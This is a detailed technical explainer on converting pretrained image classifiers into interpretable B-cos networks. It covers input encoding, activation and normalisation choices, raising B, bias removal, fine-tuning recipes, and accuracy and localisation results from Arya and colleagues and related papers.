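Arya and colleagues listed how a standard model differs from a from-scratch B-cos model, and chose for each difference which of the two the converted model should follow:

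| Property | Standard model | From-scratch B-cos model | Converted model | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 3 | 6 | 6 | Allows explanations in colour |
| Normalised inputs | yes | no | yes | The pretrained weights expect them |
| Length of weight vectors | unconstrained | scaled to 1 | unconstrained | Keeps the outputs the same |
| Activation function | ReLU | none | ReLU | The pretrained weights expect it |
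| Biases | yes | no | no | Makes explanations complete |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | Aligns weights with inputs |

In their conference slides, Arya and colleagues group these properties by their effect on the outputs. The choices for channels, input normalisation, weight length and activation function do not change the outputs, but raising B and removing biases does. Before those last two changes, the network is a B-cos network with B=1 that still has its biases.

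The layers need no conversion at this stage, because a B-cos unit with B=1 is an ordinary linear unit with its weights scaled to length one, and the converted model omits that scaling.

### Building a six-channel first layer

A standard network takes normalised images as input. Each red value r becomes r′ = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the red values in the training images. Green and blue use the same formula with their own means and standard deviations.

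The B-cos encoding adds the channel 1 − r. Its average is 1 − μ and its standard deviation is still σ, so normalising it gives

((1 − r) − (1 − μ)) / σ = −(r − μ) / σ = −r′

The new channel is a copy of the old one with the opposite sign. Arya and colleagues therefore replace each first-layer weight w with two weights, w/2 for r and −w/2 for 1 − r. Together they contribute

(w/2) · r′ + (−w/2) · (−r′) = w · r′

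which is what the original weight contributed.

For example, a red value of r = 0.6, where the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, normalises to 0.115/0.229 = +0.502. Its complement, 0.4, has an average of 0.515 and normalises to −0.502. In the standard network, a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.502 = 0.402. The rewritten network replaces it with weights of 0.4 and −0.4, which contribute 0.201 each, for the same total. In a ResNet-18, the extra channels add only 9,408 weights to the model's roughly 11.7 million.

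Any two weights that differ by w would reproduce the output, including 0.8 and 0. The even split also preserves the cosine between weights and input exactly, because the weight vector becomes shorter by a factor of √2 while the input vector becomes longer by the same factor. This matters only when B rises above 1. With 0.8 and 0, the weight vector would keep its length, every cosine in the first layer would fall to 71% of its old value, and B=2 would needlessly shrink the signal by the same factor.

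Keeping the inputs normalised undoes part of what the six-channel encoding achieves. A pixel of exactly the average colour, a mid-grey, becomes six zeros and contributes nothing. Two pixels with average green and blue but red values of 0.6 and 0.9 become +0.502 and +1.812 in the red channel, with the negatives in its complement and zeros elsewhere. Both encodings point in the same direction, so direction still separates a reddish pixel from a bluish one but no longer shows how red it is. Arya and colleagues accept normalised inputs because the pretrained weights were trained only on such inputs.

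### Why ReLU can stay

Most from-scratch B-cos networks have no activation functions, but pretrained weights developed alongside ReLU. Fortunately ReLU is a special case of MaxOut, which passes on the larger of two weighted sums, and Böhle and colleagues had already shown that MaxOut is compatible with the linear summary W(x). If the second weight vector consists of zeros, then

MaxOut(x; v, 0) = max(vᵀx, 0ᵀx) = max(vᵀx, 0) = ReLU(vᵀx)

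For any given image, the unit's effective weight vector is either v or a vector of zeros, so W(x) can include it.

Böhle and colleagues preferred MaxOut to ReLU for their networks without normalisation layers because MaxOut made these networks much easier to train. They attributed the difficulty with ReLU to units that get stuck at zero and stop learning. This is probably less of a problem in conversion, where the units already work and most architectures have normalisation layers.

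Arya and colleagues found that removing ReLU from a ResNet-18, while otherwise converting the model as usual, lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 71.5% to 63.4% in a single run. The localisation score barely changed (86.0% against 86.8%), so keeping ReLU doesn't seem to harm the explanations. A B-cos ResNet-18 trained from scratch reaches 68.7% without ReLU, which suggests that B-cos layers can work without it but that pretrained weights can't easily adapt to its removal.

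### Weight length and batch normalisation

B-cos networks trained from scratch scale each weight vector to length one so that a unit can raise its output only by aligning its weights with its input. Pretrained weight vectors vary in length, and scaling them all to one would disrupt the signal in every layer. But leaving them unscaled appears to let a unit raise its output by growing its weights instead of aligning them with the input.

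Batch normalisation closes the loophole in any layer that it follows. For the outputs y of one unit across a batch of images, it computes

BatchNorm(y) = α · (y − mean(y)) / √var(y) + β

where α and β are learned constants. If the weight vector becomes ten times longer, the cosine stays the same and y becomes ten times larger. So do its mean and its standard deviation, and the factor of ten cancels. For example, outputs of 2 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so they become −1 and +1 before α and β apply. Outputs of 20 and 60 also become −1 and +1. Longer weights gain the unit nothing, and Arya and colleagues conclude that scaling them to length one can't affect the explanations of a network built this way.

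The cancellation depends on computing the mean and variance from the current outputs, as happens during training. A trained network uses stored values instead, so dividing its weights by their lengths without adjusting those values will change its outputs.

The argument also fails wherever no normalisation layer follows, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge. The final classification layer is the clearest case. Suppose the weight vectors of two classes have lengths 2 and 1 and their logits are 4 and 3. Scaling both vectors to length 1 gives logits of 2 and 3, which changes the prediction from the first class to the second.

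Transformers are harder to convert. Their normalisation layers normalise all channels of a token together, so only a factor common to every channel cancels. Scaling each unit by its own length changes the channels relative to one another, which normalisation doesn't undo. The first fully connected layer in each transformer block also feeds into the activation function with no normalisation in between.

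Arya and colleagues left the weights unscaled in all their main experiments and report consistently good results. For six transformers they also tried scaling the weights to length one, with three runs per model:

| Model | Accuracy, unscaled weights | Accuracy, scaled weights | Difference | Epochs to match from-scratch B-cos model, unscaled | Epochs to match, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 69.3% | 68.5% | −0.8 pp | 10 | 26 |
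| ViT-Small | 75.2% | 76.0% | +0.8 pp | 10 | 24 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 76.9% | +1.6 pp | 57 | 30 |
| ViT_C-Tiny | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 pp | 10 | 28 |
| ViT_C-Small | 76.0% | 78.0% | +2.0 pp | 32 | 27 |
| ViT_C-Base | 76.7% | 78.3% | +1.6 pp | never | 32 |

Scaling made five of the six models more accurate, and the gains were much larger than the variation between runs. It also slowed early fine-tuning for both Tiny models and the ViT-Small, as one would expect if scaling disrupts the pretrained network and fine-tuning has to repair it. Starting from an equivalent model therefore saves time for small transformers but doesn't guarantee the best final accuracy. Scaled weights are also worth trying for transformers of Small size or larger when there is time for the full 90 epochs of fine-tuning. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the effect of scaling on the explanations is unknown.

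### Attention, GELU and layer normalisation

Transformers contain operations that are not linear layers, but each one multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, so the whole model can still be written as W(x)x.

An attention layer computes A(X)VX, where X holds the tokens, V is the value matrix and A(X) holds the attention weights. For a given image, A(X) is fixed, so A(X)V is one matrix. If a token has attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens whose values are 2 and 5, its output is 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9, and those two terms are the tokens' contributions. This breakdown leaves out why the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, so W(x) can assign a small contribution to a patch that matters mainly because it directs attention to other patches.

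GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use as their activation function:

GELU(x) = x · (0.5 + 0.5 · erf(x/√2))

Here erf is the error function from statistics, and the bracket rises smoothly from 0 for very negative x to 1 for very positive x. (The paper has √x where the standard formula has √2, presumably a typo.) Arya and colleagues treat the bracket as a weight that depends on the input, so GELU multiplies x by 0.841 at x = 1 and by 0.159 at x = −1.

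In a transformer, W(x) differs from the gradient even at B=1. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor that grows with x. At x = 1 this factor, which is the effective weight, is 0.841, but the gradient is 1.083 because it also includes the factor's growth. A program can read W(x) off the gradient in a ReLU network, but in a transformer it has to hold the GELU factors and attention weights fixed during the backward pass.

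The same goes for the division in layer normalisation, which uses a standard deviation computed from the current image. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation because the mean is a weighted sum of the layer's own inputs, unlike the stored average that batch normalisation subtracts after training. Only the learned constant acts as a bias. Position codes remain outside W(x), as they do in B-cos transformers trained from scratch.

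*B-cos LM* (2025) extends the conversion to language models, which use the same kinds of layer. Arya and colleagues start from classifiers that already perform their task, but *B-cos LM* starts from general pretrained models, so its fine-tuning has to teach the task and adapt the weights to the B-cos layers at the same time.

### Changes outside the table

The converted ResNet-18 also differs from the standard one in ways that the six-row comparison leaves out. It applies the classification layer at every image location and then averages the results, while a standard ResNet averages the features first and classifies once. The order makes no difference for a linear classifier, as Böhle and colleagues point out, so the swap is harmless during the rewriting, when B is still 1, but it matters once B is raised. Suppose the features at two locations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a class has the weight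 vector (1, 0). At B=1 both orders give 0.5. At B=2, classifying first still gives 0.5, but averaging first gives 0.35, because the averaged features (0.5, 0.5) have a cosine of 0.71 with the weight vector.

The fixed constant that B-cos networks add to every logit is also harmless. Two other changes do alter the function, because the converted network replaces max pooling near its input with average pooling and its batch normalisation no longer subtracts the stored average. Fine-tuning has to compensate for both, as well as for the removal of biases and the increase in B.

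Anyone converting a model can use this to check their work. If B=1 and the rewritten network keeps the biases and the original pooling and batch normalisation, it should produce the same logits as the pretrained one on any batch of images, apart from rounding and that fixed constant. A larger difference points to a mistake in the rewriting, which would be much harder to notice after fine-tuning.

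### Colour pictures of an unchanged model

With six input channels, W(x) has a weight for each colour and its complement, which let Arya and colleagues draw colour pictures of pretrained networks. The way the colours are calculated may be part of the reason those pictures are poor. Every row of W(x) is a combination of the rewritten first layer's weights, so the two weights in each pair are exact opposites. The usual drawing rule scales each pair to sum to 1, which is impossible when the weights sum to zero. A program that first sets negative weights to zero would draw red, green and blue either fully on or fully off, leaving only eight possible colours.

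The contributions are also in the wrong places, and changing the colours cannot fix this. On 3×3 grids, the linear summaries of the pretrained models score 21.2% for the ResNet-18, 20.2% for the DenseNet-121, and 24.8% and 24.2% for the ResNet-50 with V1 and V2 weights. An even spread would score 11%, and from-scratch B-cos versions of these networks score between 88% and 92%. Rewriting the models does not change their scores because it does not change the function they compute. Arya and colleagues attribute the poor explanations to the lack of alignment pressure in the original training.

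## Fine-tuning the rewritten model: B, biases and other choices

The rewritten network still lacks alignment pressure and has biases that W(x) does not include. Arya and colleagues fix this by raising B from 1 to 2 and setting the biases to zero. Because both changes alter the network's outputs, the researchers train it on ImageNet for another 90 epochs to recover the lost accuracy.

They also tried gentler versions of both changes on a ResNet-18, but making both changes before the first training step worked about as well. Some details that look minor, such as the type of batch normalisation, mattered far more.

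### The recipe

| | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW |
| Starting learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | cosine decline over 90 epochs | the same, with a warm-up for Base and Large models |
| B | 2 from the first step | 2 from the first step |
| Biases | zero from the first step | zero from the first step |
| Weight vectors | pretrained length | pretrained length |

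The learning rate for convolutional networks is a tenth of the 0.001 that Böhle and colleagues used when training from scratch. A smaller rate suits a network whose features mostly work already, because large steps could overwrite them. In the instructions for the code that Arya and colleagues released, only the Base and Large transformers use the warm-up. Large transformers also needed a longer warm-up when trained from scratch.

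The cosine schedule sets the learning rate at epoch t to

starting rate × (1 + cos(πt/90)) / 2

The learning rate falls to half its starting value at epoch 45 and to 3% of it at epoch 80, so the network has little chance to adapt to changes made late in training.

AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. B-cos transformers trained from scratch don't use this weight decay, but converted layers keep the lengths of the pretrained weight vectors, so weight decay can affect their outputs.

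The loss also has to reward large logits. Converted networks keep the constant of about −6.9 that B-cos networks add to every logit during training. This constant would cancel under a softmax loss, but removing it changed the trained ResNet-18, so the fine-tuning evidently uses a class-by-class loss such as binary cross-entropy. *B-cos LM* also uses binary cross-entropy for language models, on the grounds that it strengthens alignment pressure.

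### Three ways to raise B

A converted unit does not scale its weight vector, so it computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

For x = (3, 4) and w = (2, 0), the output is 6 at B=1, 4.65 at B=1.5 and 3.6 at B=2.

During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs to a standard size, so it can undo a general fall in the signal but can't restore the outputs' original proportions. If two image patches of equal length have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with a unit's weights, the unit responds to the better match 4 times as strongly at B=1, 8 times at B=1.5 and 16 times at B=2. The later layers learned to work with the ratio of 4, so fine-tuning has to adapt them to the larger one.

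Arya and colleagues compared setting B at once, raising it in a straight line during fine-tuning, and letting the network learn it along with the weights. They expected an immediate jump to damage the pretrained weights more than a gradual rise. But a jump is simpler, and it allows training to stop as soon as the results are good enough. Their results for the ResNet-18 were:

| Treatment of B | Accuracy | Localisation score |
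|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Set to 1.5 at once | 71.6% | 84.3% |
| Set to 2 at once | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| Rises to 2 over 5 epochs | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| Rises to 2 over 45 epochs | 71.1% | 88.8% |
| Rises to 2 over 90 epochs | 70.2% | 88.8% |
| Learned | 71.8% | 89.4% |

Each figure is the average of repeated runs, apparently three as in the main experiments, with a spread of at most 0.2 percentage points. In the same comparison, the original ResNet-18 has 69.6% accuracy and a localisation score of 21.4%, while a B-cos version trained from scratch has 68.5% accuracy and a localisation score of 87.4%.

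The slowest rise gave the lowest accuracy, 1.3 pp below the immediate jump. The learning-rate schedule probably explains this. By epoch 80, B has reached only 1.89 and the learning rate has fallen to 3% of its starting value, so the network has to adjust to the final increases with very small steps. The 45-epoch rise finishes while the learning rate is still half its starting value, and it loses only 0.4 pp. A gradual rise is therefore better completed early. A 5-epoch rise did not reduce accuracy, but it gained almost nothing over the immediate jump.

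Learning B gave the best results on both measures, beating an immediate switch to B=2 by 0.3 pp in accuracy and 1.8 pp in localisation. This is slightly surprising, because raising B shrinks a unit's output unless its weights align perfectly with the input. If the network needs large logits, training might be expected to push B back towards 1. The high localisation score suggests that this did not happen, perhaps because normalisation layers restore the size of the signal. Arya and colleagues considered the two methods on a par and chose the immediate switch because it is simpler. That is reasonable for converting many architectures, though learning B might be worth the extra effort for someone converting a single model.

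Raising B from 1 to 1.5 achieves about 94% of the improvement in localisation that comes from raising it to 2. For the ResNet-18, B=1.5 has no advantage over B=2, because accuracy is practically the same at both values. However, *B-cos LM* uses B=1.5 for its language models, so the usual value for images isn't necessarily right elsewhere.

Setting B to 2 at once made the fine-tuned ResNet-18 0.9 pp more accurate than the same fine-tuning at B=1. Of the methods that raised B, only increasing it over 90 epochs gave a less accurate model than B=1, by 0.4 pp. In the from-scratch experiments on CIFAR-10, B=2 was slightly worse than B=1, so the effect of B on accuracy may depend on the network and its starting weights. The comparison with the original ResNet-18 is less informative because the converted models had 90 extra epochs of training, and even the B=1 model ended 1.0 pp above the original.

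### Removing biases or letting them decay

For the biases, Arya and colleagues compared keeping them, removing them before fine-tuning, and shrinking them during fine-tuning with weight decay. Decay pulls each bias towards zero at every step, while the classification loss can push it back if the network benefits from it. A stronger decay setting leaves less bias at the end, possibly at the expense of accuracy. All five versions of the ResNet-18 use B=2:

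| Treatment of biases | Accuracy | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Removed at once | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| Decay of 0.2 | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Decay of 0.5 | 71.4% | 90.2% |
| Decay of 0.9 | 71.6% | 91.2% |

These results are also averages over repeated runs. Accuracy varied by up to 0.3 pp between runs of the same setting, so the settings cannot be ranked by accuracy. They can be ranked by localisation score, which varied by at most 0.5 pp.

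Strong bias decay gives a localisation score 3.6 percentage points higher than immediate removal at the same accuracy. Arya and colleagues still used immediate removal for their main experiments because it is simple and performs well. Immediate removal also guarantees completeness, meaning that W(x)x equals the output. Decay does not, because small biases can remain, such as 0.01 in each of thousands of units, and a high localisation score would not show the resulting error.

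Someone who uses decay can check this by subtracting W(x)x and the fixed logit constant from y(x) for a set of images. If the remainder is small, they can set the biases to exactly zero and measure the accuracy again. A large drop would mean the network still relied on them and needs more fine-tuning.

The 40-point improvement in localisation is specific to the ResNet-18. When Arya and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50 with V1 weights, removing the biases hardly changed its localisation score. A network with biases can therefore still localise well, and completeness is the more general reason to remove them.

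In the table, the converted ResNet-18 is 0.3 pp less accurate with biases than without them, although Böhle and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss in from-scratch models to missing biases. Biases may still matter when training starts from random weights, for instance by making the early stages easier. A pretrained network has already passed through those stages and may no longer need them. The table covers only one architecture, so the result may not hold for deeper networks.

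### Why one change is not enough

Both tables contain the same result for a model with B=2 and no biases, so the models in the first table presumably had no biases either. Putting the two together shows how the changes combine in the ResNet-18's localisation score:

| | Biases kept | Biases removed |
|---|---|---|
| B=1 | 21.4% (original network, not fine-tuned) | 33.9% |
| B=2 | 47.2% | 87.6% |

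Removing the biases raises the score by 12.5 pp at B=1 but by 40.4 pp at B=2. Raising B from 1 to 2 adds 25.8 pp with biases and 53.7 pp without them. The original network had no extra fine-tuning, so changes measured against it include any effect of the fine-tuning itself.

One plausible reason is that biases can raise the score of the correct class or lower that of a wrong one, which reduces the pressure on the weights to align with the image. Removing the biases at B=1 prevents this but leaves no pressure to align. A conversion that makes only one of the changes would therefore yield much poorer explanations than a full one, while taking nearly as much computing time.

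### Four ways to spoil a conversion

Arya and colleagues also changed one component of the ResNet-18 recipe at a time. They ran each test only once, so small differences mean little, but the larger differences far exceed the variation between repeated runs in the other experiments.

- Using ordinary, centred batch normalisation lowered the localisation score by 58 pp.
- Pooling the features before the classification layer lowered the localisation score by 23 pp.
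- Removing ReLU lowered accuracy by 8.1 pp.
- Leaving out the fixed logit constant lowered accuracy by 0.7 pp and raised the localisation score by 5.2 pp.

Keeping centred batch normalisation is probably the easiest mistake to make. The average that this layer subtracts is a stored statistic from the training images, not a bias parameter, so code that sets all bias parameters to zero doesn't affect it. If a unit's stored average is 4, its standard deviation is 2 and its current output is 5, centred normalisation gives (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5, while uncentred normalisation gives 5/2 = 2.5. In the centred network, W(x) accounts for the 2.5 but omits the −4/2 = −2 that comes from subtracting the average.

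The resulting localisation score is below 30%, close to that of an unconverted network, even though the model has B=2 and no bias parameters. Someone who gets such a score after a long fine-tuning run should check the normalisation layers before adjusting B or the learning rate.

The order of pooling and classification matters because of the cosine in the last layer. Take a class with weight vector (1, 0) and two image locations with features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the network classifies each location first, the cosines are 1 and 0.6 and the outputs are 1 and 0.36, so the first location supplies 74% of the logit. If the network averages the features first, both locations are scaled by the same cosine. Their contributions stay in the ratio 1 to 0.6, and the first location supplies only 62.5%. Classifying first lets the network suppress weak evidence at each location, which keeps the contributions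 on the object. The experiment names in the released code indicate that Arya and colleagues also reordered the pooling in their transformers.

The pretrained weights depend on ReLU, so a converted classifier has to keep it. *B-cos LM* removes the activation function only from the prediction head on top of the language model, because activation functions such as tanh made explanations less local and caused numerical problems when computing them. It expected a B above 1 to supply enough non-linearity to compensate. Language models usually get a new head for each task anyway, so changing the head loses less than removing ReLU throughout a trained classifier would.

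The effect of the logit constant is harder to interpret. Without the constant, an output of zero corresponds to a probability of 50% instead of 0.1%. The network then has to output about −6.9 for every absent class to reach 0.1%, so each training image must supply strong negative evidence against almost 1,000 classes.

This could raise the localisation score without improving the pictures. In a grid image, the cells showing other classes would contribute negatively to the class under test. The grid pointing game counts only positive contributions, so those cells would be excluded and the correct cell's share would rise. Böhle and colleagues had found that strongly negative logits for wrong classes could draw explanations to the image borders. A 5.2 pp gain from a single run is therefore a weak reason to leave out the constant, especially as accuracy fell.

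### Weight scaling in transformers

Scaling the weight vectors to length one, which made five of six transformers more accurate in the previous section's three-run comparison, can also determine whether a converted model beats both the standard model and a B-cos model trained from scratch. For ViT_C-Base, the standard model has 76.8% accuracy and the from-scratch B-cos version 77.1%. Conversion reaches 76.7% with unscaled weights and 78.3% with scaled weights. This suggests that, at least at this size, the weaker result came from leaving the weights unscaled rather than from a problem with converting larger transformers that have a convolutional stem. The tests did not include the Large models.

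It is unclear why scaling should raise accuracy. The scaled models may simply have suited the learning rate and weight decay better.

### Grid patterns from downsampling

Explanations from B-cos networks sometimes show a fine, regular grid pattern over the image. A person would notice this fault immediately, but it hardly changes how much of the contribution falls in each cell of a grid pointing test, so a network can have it and still get a good localisation score.

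*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern to convolutions with a stride of 2, which keep only every second value in each direction. This can turn fine detail into a false coarse signal, an effect called aliasing. For example, if neighbouring values alternate between 1 and −1, only a constant row of 1s remains. In a B-cos layer, the false signal enters both the weighted sum and the cosine factor, and W(x) then shows it faithfully.

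To fix this, they replace each of these convolutions with a stride-1 convolution and a separate downsampling step that removes detail too fine for the smaller grid. They tested two versions. BlurPool blurs the values before discarding some of them, which would turn the alternating row into zeros. ASAP splits the feature map into spatial frequencies, removes those too high for the smaller grid to represent, and converts the rest back. Both operations are linear, so they add no bias and W(x) stays complete.

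The change made explanations more accurate on chest X-rays. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to detect pneumonia, the average overlap between the explanation and the boxes that mark the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10%. Classification accuracy was not significantly lower than the unmodified B-cos network's. These results cover three random seeds and five data splits.

In the paper's formula, the convolution comes before the downsampling, but the accompanying text describes the reverse, so anyone implementing the remedy will need to check the code. The order would make little difference to what the network can compute with an ordinary convolution and a simple blur, but it matters more in a B-cos layer because blurring the input changes the cosine.

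### Settings in the released code

In the code that Arya and colleagues released, the commands for evaluating classifiers load the weights from the end of training. This is stricter than the 600-epoch from-scratch recipe, where Böhle and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose between the final weights and a running average.

The code lists two ResNet-50 experiments, one with the suffix "V1" and one with no suffix. The one with no suffix presumably starts from the more accurate V2 weights. Mixing them up would change the starting accuracy by 4.8 pp and could make a correct conversion look like a failed one.

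The localisation command for a ResNet-18 sets smoothing to 15, which is presumably the width in pixels of the window used to average the contribution map. Positive and negative contributions from neighbouring pixels can cancel when smoothed, so the same weights may score differently without smoothing. Smoothing can also hide fine grid patterns.

For transformers, the instructions specify 2×2 grids and a stride of 112 pixels. With images 224 pixels wide, each grid measures 448 by 448 pixels, so the network runs on nine overlapping windows, three across and three down. A different stride would change the computing time and the amount of context around each patch, so scores from different strides are not strictly comparable.

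The converted ImageNet classifiers are available to download for people who don't need to convert their own network. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but the weights were trained on ImageNet, whose terms allow only non-commercial use. Arya and colleagues leave it to users to check whether those terms permit their application.

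## Judging the accuracy and training cost of converted classifiers

The twelve classifiers that Arya and colleagues converted in 2024 are, on average, about as accurate as the pretrained models they started from. However, conversion includes 90 epochs of extra training, which would have improved most of the standard models too. Standard models given the same extra training are about 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the converted ones. This gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to the B-cos changes because it excludes the benefit of longer training.

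### Accuracy before and after conversion

Ten of the twelve conversions compare as follows with their pretrained sources and with B-cos models trained from scratch for 90 epochs:

| Model | Source | From-scratch B-cos | Converted | Converted vs source | Converted vs from-scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | +1.7 pp | +2.8 pp |
| ResNet-50, V1 weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.6% | +0.5 pp | +0.7 pp |
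| ResNet-50, V2 weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | −3.6 pp | +1.4 pp |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | +1.9 pp | +2.7 pp |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | −1.0 pp | +9.3 pp |
| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | +0.8 pp | +6.0 pp |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 0.0 pp | +0.9 pp |
| ViT_C-Tiny | 72.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | −0.3 pp | +5.0 pp |
| ViT_C-Small | 75.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | +0.3 pp | +1.5 pp |
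| ViT_C-Base | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | −0.1 pp | −0.4 pp |

The other two conversions are the Large transformers, whose sources have 75.8% and 77.9% accuracy. Neither converted model beat its source.

Five converted models are more accurate than their sources, although ViT_C-Small's 0.3 pp gain is barely larger than the variation between repeated runs. Three of the four clearer gains are in convolutional networks that torchvision had trained with its older, shorter recipe. Those networks probably still had room to improve, and almost any sensible further training might have helped them.

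The ResNet-50 with V2 weights was the most accurate pretrained model and lost the most accuracy when converted. The other nine models in the table gained 0.4 pp on average, so this one network has a large effect on any overall figure.

### The average gain over from-scratch models

Converted models beat B-cos models trained from scratch by 2.5 pp on average, but about two thirds of the total gain comes from three small transformers, ViT-Tiny (9.3 pp), ViT-Small (6.0 pp) and ViT_C-Tiny (5.0 pp). The other nine models gained about 1.1 pp on average, and the median over all twelve is about 1.5 pp. For a ResNet or a larger transformer, the median is a more realistic expectation than the 2.5 pp average.

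Small B-cos transformers probably did so badly when trained from scratch because good weights are hard to find from a random start. They seem to have enough capacity, since the converted ViT-Tiny has the same number of weight vectors as a from-scratch B-cos version and comes within 1.0 pp of the standard model's accuracy. It still reaches 68.5% when its weight vectors are scaled to length one, as in a from-scratch model. The activation function may also matter, since the converted model keeps it and most from-scratch B-cos networks have none.

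The converted models in this comparison received more training in total. A standard transformer trained for 90 epochs and then converted over another 90 has had 180, while a B-cos transformer trained from scratch has had 90. The longer, better-tuned training of the 2022 B-cos DenseNet-121 added 1.1 pp, most of the 1.5 pp median gain from conversion. The extra training doesn't matter to someone who downloads the source model for free, but it makes the 1.5 pp gain weak evidence that conversion finds better B-cos networks than direct training with equal effort.

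### Giving standard models the same extra training

In an appendix, Arya and colleagues trained the standard models for the same 90 extra epochs without the B-cos changes. The standard models then beat the converted ones in ten of the twelve pairs and averaged about 0.7 pp higher across all twelve. If the B-cos changes made no difference, standard models would win at least ten of twelve independent comparisons only about 2% of the time. These comparisons are not fully independent, because several of the networks belong to the same family, but the direction of the result is fairly clear.

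The ResNet-50 V2 lost accuracy even when fine-tuned as a standard model. The averages imply that the other eleven standard models gained about 1 pp each from fine-tuning, while their converted versions gained about 0.3 pp over the same sources. A converted model that matches its source is therefore usually less accurate than the source would be after plain fine-tuning.

The gap could be somewhat larger or smaller with different recipes. Arya and colleagues developed their recipe for conversion, so standard models might do better with another learning rate, which would widen the gap. But the main conversions left the weight vectors unscaled. Arya and colleagues also tried scaling them in six transformers, and using those versions would raise the converted average by 0.5 pp and shrink the gap to about 0.2 pp. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of the accuracy loss, somewhere between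 zero and one percentage point.

### What the starting weights contribute

Most of the ResNet-50 V2's accuracy loss comes from the fine-tuning, probably because ninety epochs under a different training recipe undo part of the gains from its long original training.

Arya and colleagues also converted the ResNet-50 from other starting weights, including those from DINO and CLIP. DINO learns from images without labels, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

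| Starting weights for the ResNet-50 | Accuracy after conversion |
|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% |
| CLIP | 75.3% |
| Torchvision V1 | 76.6% |
| DINO | 77.0% |
| Torchvision V2 | 77.3% |

The V2 source is 4.8 pp more accurate than the V1 source, but after conversion with this recipe the difference is only 0.7 pp, about 15% of the original lead. Other strong source models will probably lose most of their advantage too, unless users change the recipe. An obvious change to try is fine-tuning with augmentation closer to the source's original, and a short test on the standard model would show whether this helps before anyone trains the B-cos version.

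The DINO result suggests that the source model doesn't need to have been a classifier. Starting from DINO's weights gave a slightly more accurate B-cos model than starting from the V1 weights, which were already trained to classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP's weights gave an accuracy 1.3 pp lower than V1 but 2.6 pp higher than random weights. The CLIP result is for an ordinary ImageNet classifier that starts from CLIP's image encoder, so it doesn't measure whether conversion preserves CLIP's ability to work with text.

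Comparison with the random start overstates the value of pretraining. The random start reaches 72.7%, which is 3.2 pp below the 75.9% of the B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch, also for 90 epochs. The conversion recipe's low learning rate probably explains the gap, because a random network's weights must change much more than a pretrained network's. The V2 weights add 4.6 pp over the random start but only 1.4 pp over Böhle and colleagues' model.

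### New runs from random weights

ImageNet runs in the 2025 chest X-ray paper by Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper support this reading. They trained standard and B-cos networks from random weights for 90 epochs, using the same low learning rate of 0.0001 for both:

| Architecture | Standard | B-cos | B-cos with the two artefact-reducing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 72.2% | 71.3% and 70.7% |
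| DenseNet-121 | 67.8% | 66.8% | 65.8% and 65.8% |

The B-cos ResNet-50 reaches almost the same accuracy as the randomly initialised model in the conversion experiments. The standard ResNet-50 is 5.7 percentage points less accurate than torchvision's V1 model, so the low learning rate lowers the accuracy of a randomly initialised network whether or not it has B-cos layers.

These runs are useful because both kinds of network were trained with the same recipe, which is rare for convolutional networks. But each figure comes from a single run, the networks were far from their best accuracy, and which kind is more accurate depends on the architecture, so the runs neither confirm nor contradict the 0.7 pp estimate. By contrast, the changes that remove grid patterns from explanations lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 pp in all four cases, which matters to anyone adding them to an ImageNet model.

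Kleinmann and colleagues also measured the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a class a higher score on a random image of that class than on a random image of another class. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 99.0% and the standard one 99.7%, although the B-cos network had the better top-1 accuracy. The B-cos DenseNet-121 also scored lower than the standard one, at 99.1% against 99.6%. AUROC compares one class's scores across images, whereas top-1 accuracy compares the scores of different classes on one image. An application that raises an alert whenever one class's score passes a fixed threshold depends more on the comparison across images, so someone who checks only top-1 accuracy could miss a loss that matters for that application.

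### Conversion or 600 epochs from scratch?

The most accurate B-cos ResNet-50 in these experiments reached 79.5%, 2.2 percentage points above the best converted model. Böhle and colleagues trained it from scratch for 600 epochs with heavy augmentation.

That run took more computing, but not in proportion to its 600 epochs, because it trained on smaller images. Images of 176 by 176 pixels have about 62% as many pixels as images of 224 by 224. If computing time is proportional to the number of pixels, 600 epochs at the smaller size take as long as about 370 at the larger one. That is roughly four times the computing time of a 90-epoch conversion, assuming the conversion used 224-pixel images.

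The result shows that a B-cos ResNet-50 can exceed 77.3%, so the B-cos layers cannot be limiting the converted model's accuracy. A longer conversion with heavier augmentation might close the gap, since it would combine good starting weights with a recipe known to work for B-cos networks. The from-scratch model gained accuracy but localised slightly worse, scoring 86.2% compared with 90.2% after 90 epochs.

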